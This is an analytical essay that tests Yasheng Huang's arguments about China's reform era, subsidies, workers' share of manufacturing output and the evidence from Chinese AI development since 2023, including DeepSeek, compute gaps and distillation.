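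The strongest objection is that growth did not slow after the reversal. It averaged roughly 10 per cent a year in the 1980s, the 1990s and the 2000s. Huang accepts this and replies that household income matters more than GDP, and that Western demand kept the factories busy. This reply defends his argument about welfare well but gives much less support to his forecasts. If growth survived twenty years of less liberal politics, such politics may take a very long time to hurt an economy, or other factors may offset the harm for decades.

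His comparison with the 1980s also favors that decade more than it seems to. Huang cites an estimate by the economist Martin Ravallion that about two-thirds of the poverty reduction in the 1980s came from undoing Mao's mismanagement, which a country can do only once. Rural incomes would probably have grown more slowly in the 1990s even if the policies of the 1980s had continued. The credit figures are harder to explain this way, because gradual catch-up would not make lending collapse within a few years. On balance, Huang argues convincingly that the state damaged the prospects of rural households, but his case that it slowed the whole economy is weaker.

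### Two turning points

Huang dates the end of the reform era to 2018, but his own data show a bigger political break in 1989. His research assistants counted leaders' names in 3,116 editorials in the People's Daily, the party newspaper. The editorials named the party chief about 15 times a year in the 1980s, 59 times a year under Jiang Zemin, 42 under Hu Jintao and 118 in Xi's first years. Mentions rose about fourfold after Tiananmen and less than threefold from Hu to Xi.

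Huang uses the two dates for different arguments. He defines the reform era by the party's break with Mao, which in his view lasted until 2018. In *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, he told Kuo that for most of those forty years China benefited from competition between regions. Chinese provinces ran overlapping industries that had to compete, whereas the Soviet Union gave each republic a speciality. That competition helps to explain why growth continued after 1989. Under his two dates, the 1990s belong both to the era he praises for its openness and to the reversal he blames for today's problems.

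Huang argues that the statism that came after 2018 differs in kind from the state capitalism of the 1990s, when business owners still decided what to build. Owners now keep the profits but lose much of the control, partly through party branches inside private firms. Even so, he accepts that some of his concerns eased under Xi, as inequality fell and the poorest fifth did better relative to GDP growth. He says these gains relied on transfers from the cities, which will be hard to afford in a slower economy.

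One forecast in the book can already be checked against events. Huang writes that China found two outlets for its surplus production, exports until 2008 and property after that, and that both are closing. Property has stayed weak, but FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that Chinese exports grew by nearly 20 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026. Foreign governments may still shut the export outlet, but they hadn't by the middle of 2026.

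### Subsidies

Huang's 2024 remark on subsidies came with qualifications. He told Mazzocco and Barocas that subsidies still gave firms "an extra push", but that the underlying problem was broader than subsidies for electric cars and solar panels, and lay in unreformed land rights, household registration and labour markets.

The push looks larger than Huang allowed. MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites an IMF estimate that subsidies amount to about 4.5 per cent of Chinese GDP. FDD says the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, reportedly attributes 60 per cent of Chinese firms' recent gains in world market share to subsidies.

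Subsidised firms can all expand at once and then cut prices until few of them make money. Chinese officials call this self-defeating competition "involution", and IGCC describes how Beijing summoned solar executives to close underused factories. Huang's claim is reasonably accurate if "harm" means thin profits and too many factories, but wrong if it means that subsidies no longer help Chinese companies beat foreign ones.

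### The absolute-advantage economy

In a March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises, Huang wrote that critics were focusing on the wrong subsidy and that "the far bigger subsidy comes from Chinese workers". He argued that low pay makes capital cheap by leaving more of it to firms and the state, which use it to build more factories.

In the textbook account of trade, countries specialise according to comparative advantage. As a country gets good at making cars, its wages rise, sewing T-shirts there becomes too expensive, and the sewing moves to a poorer country. Huang thinks low pay has let China keep both industries, which is why he calls it an "absolute-advantage economy".

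The description is partly right, and some of the textbook process is under way. China's share of world clothing exports has fallen from nearly 40 per cent in the mid-2010s to about 30 per cent, and Yang (2026), in *Blue-collar workers propelled China's rise. Their jobs are vanishing*, lists the move of jobs to cheaper countries among the reasons Chinese workers are struggling. A country that sells far more than it buys also has to lend or invest the difference abroad, so its advantage lasts only as long as other countries accept the deficits. Huang points to the same imbalance in his essay. According to Hvylya's report of it, China has 35 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity and 11 per cent of its consumption.

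### What workers get from 100 yuan

According to Huang's figures, workers received 6.30 yuan for every 100 yuan of manufacturing output in 1992, 1.80 yuan in 2010 and about 3.30 yuan in 2024. A South China Morning Post columnist quoted these figures in September 2026 in a piece urging Beijing to put wages before the AI race. InternetUA's *Оглядач закликав Китай зосередитися на зарплатах, а не на перегонах ШІ* (2026) summarises the column.

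The 3.30 per cent share appears to be wages divided by gross output, the full value of what factories make, because Hvylya describes it as a share of "total manufacturing output" and sets it beside United Nations figures on the same basis. Most of the other 96.70 yuan pays for steel, parts and electricity, often from other factories, rather than going to profit. If a factory producing 100 yuan of goods spends 75 yuan on these inputs and adds 25 yuan of value itself, its workers' 3.30 yuan is about 13 per cent of the value added.

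The gap between countries also shrinks when wages are measured against value added instead of output. In the United Nations data for 2016, wages were 4 per cent of output in China, 5 per cent in India and 12 per cent in the United States, so the American share was three times China's. But American factories add more of the value themselves, perhaps 38 dollars in every 100 of output. Their workers get about 32 per cent of value added, against 16 per cent in China, so the gap is still large at two to one.

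The 2010 figure has a more serious problem. Official statistics for that year give about 36 million manufacturing workers in "urban units", a category that left out most private firms, with average pay of about 31,000 yuan. Their total pay equals 1.8 per cent of the 61 trillion yuan of output from all of China's larger manufacturers, including private ones. If Huang calculated his figure this way, he counted the output of private factories but not most of their workers' wages, a surprising oversight for a scholar of China's private sector. Those manufacturers employed more than 80 million people, and including all of them, even at lower private-sector pay, would raise the share above 3 per cent. Some of the apparent fall since 1992 would then reflect workers moving from state to private firms.

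Even taken at face value, the series shows the share nearly doubling after 2010, mostly under Xi, so the squeeze didn't keep getting worse. Pay can also rise when the share falls. At 3.3 per cent instead of 6.3, a worker earns more than before as long as output per worker has at least doubled, and in China it has risen many times over.

Hvylya quotes Huang as putting the monthly minimum wage for 2024 at $692 in Vietnam and $543 in China. These figures must already be adjusted for local prices, because at market exchange rates Vietnam's highest regional minimum was under $200 and Shanghai's was about $370. China also has no single national minimum wage. A better measure of the trend is China's minimum wage relative to GDP per person, which fell from 37 per cent in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2024.

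Even so, Chinese consumption is low on any measure. According to InternetUA, China's nearly 300 million migrant workers earned an average of 5,075 yuan a month in 2025, only 2.3 per cent more than the year before. Huang's remedies in the March essay were collective bargaining, social security, a higher minimum wage and an end to caps on pay.

### The China shock and AI

Huang (2026) discusses manufacturing and AI together in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, an essay published in TIME on 14 November 2026. "China shock" is economists' name for the loss of American factory jobs after Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. Huang begins with unease in America, where voters in 10 states had just decided 40 local ballot measures on data centres. Limits on building them won more than 70 per cent of the vote in 30 of those contests. He adds a geopolitical worry that he thinks has mostly stayed within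 policy circles. He warns that China's dominance in manufacturing and the rise of AI could create new economic imbalances "on a massive scale".

The warning says "could" rather than "will", but the wage argument suggests how it might come true. Yang describes a deliberate drive to automate Chinese factories that is already putting people out of work. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis whom the September column also quoted, fears that AI will speed this up. Automation would make China's goods even cheaper and leave its households with less to spend, so China would have to export more of its output. It would also make cheap labour matter less. If China still had an advantage after full automation, it would have to come from capital, engineers and supply chains, and raising Chinese wages would no longer do much to reduce it.

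## Chinese AI since 2023 as evidence for and against him

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything like it, and Washington had just barred Chinese developers from buying the best Nvidia chips. The Chinese models that followed generally did worse, even in Chinese (Gordon 2025, *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*). In June 2023 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, co-wrote a Foreign Affairs article called "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess".

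Events seemed to support Huang's view. From 2020 to 2022 Beijing fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, halted Ant Group's share sale and investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi. ChatGPT, the most important new computing product in years, then came from America rather than China. But Europe and Japan, which have far more political freedom than China, didn't produce it either.

Beijing then changed course. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. Draft rules in April 2023 would have required AI developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which is effectively impossible. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July adopted many of their suggestions.

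On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It matched OpenAI's o1, which was only a few months older. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's predecessor, V3, had cost about $6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research. American technology shares then lost more than $1 trillion in value. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," Ding told Gordon, referring to China's ability to produce cutting-edge breakthroughs.

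The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, found that the American lead in model performance had nearly gone. That April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models were still several months or more behind. Both assessments can be right, because a few points on a test may represent months of work, especially when the best models all score near the maximum. Chan (2026) also described a clear American lead in long tasks that models carry out by themselves.

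### The position in 2026

China leads in the use of open-weight models and trails at the frontier. Developers who wanted an open model used to choose Meta's Llama, but according to Chan, Alibaba's Qwen is now more popular. Most of the best American models are closed, and their owners sell access to them. A free model appeals to anyone short of money, so it can be popular without being the best. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held in Shanghai in July, notes that Alibaba was keeping some of its models more closed. The open-weight ones therefore may not show everything China can do.

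The American advantage in compute is much larger. Guo and Xu estimate China's compute at about a fifth of the American level. Chan describes American data centres that need around a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He attributes the Chinese shortage to export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital.

Chinese developers also use machines abroad. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference estimated that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and Graylin concluded that frontier training still relied largely on advanced Nvidia hardware reached through offshore partners. This supports Huang's doubt that any country can manage alone in semiconductors. But Chan reports that domestic suppliers had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least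 90 per cent before 2023.

Counts of private investment overstate the American advantage because they leave out Chinese state funds, but adding those funds doesn't close the gap. ITIF's totals for investment in Chinese AI companies and for Chinese government venture funds add up to $270 billion, assuming no overlap and counting state money since 2000. That is less than half of what ITIF counts for American AI companies from 2014 to 2024 alone. Beijing has since announced a venture fund of one trillion yuan, about $138 billion, but it covers advanced technology in general.

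Spending by large companies widens the gap again. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much in a year as Alibaba.

It is harder to say which country is gaining more economically. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that a technology with many uses makes a country powerful when ordinary businesses adopt it, and that China is slow at this. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Ding's argument is about adoption, so R1 doesn't refute it, but most of his figures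 predate chatbots.

The newer evidence is mixed. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Downloads show developers' interest but bring in little money. Graylin found that Chinese companies earned little at home from chatbots and other text services, and increasingly depended on customers abroad. Huang describes the same dependence in Chinese manufacturing.

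Robotics has a similar gap between supply and use. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but people still do roughly 80 per cent of its assembly work by hand. China may gain more from AI in factories than America, though robot shipments don't show that it already has.

### Innovation without political freedom

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, makes the most direct case against views like Huang's. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) argues that China has practised "smart authoritarianism". The party relies more on subtle censorship and digital surveillance than on open violence, gives universities and private firms room to work, and spends heavily on research. She notes that China still censors ideas yet has overtaken Japan, Germany and France in the Global Innovation Index. She treats the crackdown that began in 2020 as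 part of the model, since the party balances growth against its own survival and eased up on technology companies after 2023.

Huang and Lind both credit private firms and selective economic opening, but they disagree about whether the party can keep adjusting. Lind expects it to tighten and loosen control as needed, whereas Huang thinks the 2018 changes removed the restraints on a leader who tightens it too far. The 2023 loosening is good evidence for Lind because it came under the same leader and without political reform.

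But the sequence also fits Huang's idea of directional liberalism, in which entrepreneurs respond to the direction politics is moving. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, as policy was easing. If Singer and Sheehan are right about the cycle, success should lead to tighter control, and there are some signs that it has. Graylin cites press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

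Chan's testimony is also evidence against Huang because it shows how much Chinese engineers have done despite a shortage that should have held them back. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs less computing because it activates only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek also found a way to use less computing when selecting which earlier parts of a text a model attends to, and other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, adopted it. Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry later.

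Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, agrees that China is weak at original breakthroughs but thinks this matters less than Western critics suppose. In a September 2025 article translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he says China is better at going "from 1 to 10", turning an existing invention into a cheap and reliable product, than "from 0 to 1". He attributes the weakness to a tradition of learning for practical use. He writes that not losing would amount to winning for China, and he wants the government to spend less on basic research and instead buy AI for hospitals, schools and state companies.

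By July 2026 Huang Ping was less relaxed. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports his warning that rigid, top-down evaluation in state universities was stifling the creativity that AI breakthroughs require. He wanted leading companies to take over basic research and the training of talent. Although he wants China to win, his criticism is nearly the same as Yasheng Huang's complaint about uniformity.

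None of these critics answers Yasheng Huang by name. Lind's essay disputes a scholarly consensus and cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and Chan was advising Congress on American policy. The translator of Huang Ping's article, rather than Huang Ping, mentions Yasheng Huang, in an introduction. The critics who have confronted Yasheng Huang directly, such as Debin Ma, mostly disputed his account of history.

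### An exception in a weakening system?

Several writers accept that DeepSeek is impressive but deny that it is strong evidence about China as a whole. Groenewegen-Lau, in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*, a MERICS commentary from April 2025, points out that the company's money came mainly from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Venture capital in China fell by 32 per cent in 2024 to $33 billion, compared with $178 billion in the United States and $51 billion in Europe. In 2020 the Chinese market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's. Groenewegen-Lau blames the decline partly on the retreat of foreign investors, whom both Beijing and Washington have discouraged, and expects state money to be a poor replacement.

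This is strong evidence that Chinese start-up finance has deteriorated, and it fits Huang's account of why the earlier technology companies succeeded. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, because Alibaba can fund models from its other businesses and DeepSeek didn't need venture capital. Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot have kept producing strong models since the commentary appeared, so DeepSeek no longer looks like an isolated case.

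The economist George Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, calls DeepSeek an island of technological excellence in a mostly sluggish economy. The advanced industries that Beijing favours made up about 13 per cent of GDP in 2022. He compares China with Japan. In 1987, an American academic predicted that Japan would make "spectacular advances" in semiconductors, robotics and other fields. Japan kept its excellent companies, but its share of the world economy shrank.

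The comparison with Japan supports Huang's pessimism about growth better than his pessimism about technology. Japan's economy stagnated for reasons that had little to do with dictatorship, and the country kept making some of the best industrial robots in the world. China's economy could also stagnate while the country keeps making some of the best AI.

### How much did China copy?

Another reply is that Chinese developers have relied on distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Chan notes that Anthropic has attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google have documented others. Chan testified at a committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", but he listed distillation as only one of several likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind,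 along with more efficient models, smuggled chips and the use of computers abroad.

He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. The cheaper designs he describes are engineering ideas, which a developer can't get just by collecting a rival's answers. Still, distillation could explain a good part of how quickly Chinese models catch up after each American release, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

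Huang's theory is better supported if distillation explains more of China's AI progress. He argues that a uniform country can benefit from variety elsewhere, and we can infer that copying the outputs of American models would be a modern example. But this would also be awkward for his theory, because China would be borrowing from America without the students, joint laboratories and foreign investors that he thinks such borrowing requires.

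### Thirteen centuries of problem sets

Huang has given the imperial exams some credit for Chinese AI. In August 2026, Huang (2026) wrote in *Who Was the Most Consequential Emperor in Chinese History?* that he didn't think it was an exaggeration to trace China's AI capabilities and its Mathematical Olympiad trophies to 1,300 years of "doing problem sets again and again". MIT Sloan quotes the passage from the version in the magazine ThinkChina. Huang credits the exam system with a strong work ethic, high verbal and numerical literacy and a fiercely competitive spirit.

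This is an odd claim from someone who argues that the same exams made China less inventive. Both could be true if exam culture produces people who are very good at solving problems others have set, but discourages them from posing new ones. China would then catch up quickly and rarely lead, much as Huang Ping says. But this too is an inference, and the original claim has other problems. The keju tested the classics, not mathematics, and it can't explain why China was far behind in 2022 and close behind in 2025.

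Steven Postrel, a reader who replied to Huang under the post, asked why the rewards for doing something else didn't rise if so many talented people were preparing for the exams. He suspected that the state must also have suppressed the alternatives. Talented Chinese graduates now have an alternative in private AI companies, so if Postrel is right, how the party treats those companies matters more than any habit left over from the exams.

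### Does DeepSeek refute Huang?

Huang already thought in 2018 that China was surging ahead in AI, and he doesn't claim that autocracies can't innovate, a claim R1 would refute. DeepSeek is a problem for a narrower part of his argument, the importance of foreign money and laboratories. ChinaTalk reported that the company had taken no outside funding at the time, and Stanford's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes its recruits as recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities.

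One defence, inferred from Huang's theory, is that DeepSeek was a late product of the reform era. It developed in Hangzhou, where Alibaba had built up a pool of talent and international capital was close by in Shanghai, and it trained its models on Nvidia chips. But according to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek preferred candidates born around 1998, who turned 20 around 2018, when Huang says the era ended. Although their universities were products of reform, much of their own training came afterwards, which weakens this defence. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, so the supply of talent has not run out so far.

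A second defence, also an inference, is that variety survived inside private firms. DeepSeek had a flat organisation in which employees largely chose their own tasks. In an interview that Georgetown University's CSET translated as *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo praises DeepSeek's small teams of young researchers, who worked mostly without supervision. Huang's term "scope" covers different kinds of organisation as well as different opinions, so this defence fits his theory better than the first.

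DeepSeek's chatbot repeats the government's line on Taiwan and Tiananmen, as Magnus notes, but the company's engineers still built a model that matched OpenAI's. If freedom to choose an engineering problem is enough for innovation, the party can suppress political variety and keep technical variety, which would also support much of Lind's argument. Huang's history of the keju implies that the two kinds of variety are harder to separate, because he blames the decline of invention partly on the loss of rival religions and philosophies.

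The three readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading of DeepSeek | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| A counterexample to Huang | Chinese developers keep pace or pull ahead as state control tightens, and state-run laboratories do as well as private ones |
| A late product of the reform era | New firms and younger researchers, with fewer foreign ties, produce less original work than the generation before |
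| Variety inside private firms | Companies that stay independent keep innovating, while those under closer state control fall behind |

DeepSeek may test the last reading. Graylin says it is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups, many of which resist because state ownership hurts them abroad. If DeepSeek becomes more cautious while its independent rivals don't, Huang will have a good case. But one company could decline for many reasons, so comparing dozens of firms before and after the state invested would be far more convincing.

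A general slowdown in Chinese AI would be harder to interpret. American chip controls or better defences against distillation could cause one whatever Beijing did. Huang would need to show that Chinese AI had slowed in ways that a shortage of chips doesn't explain, for instance in research that needs little compute.

His theory fits almost any result. He can attribute success to the reform era or to surviving variety, and failure to statism, and he has set no date by which the slowdown should appear. The theory would be much easier to test if he chose his measures of scope in advance, such as state shareholdings and research with foreign co-authors, and said how far scope would have to fall by those measures before Chinese AI suffered.
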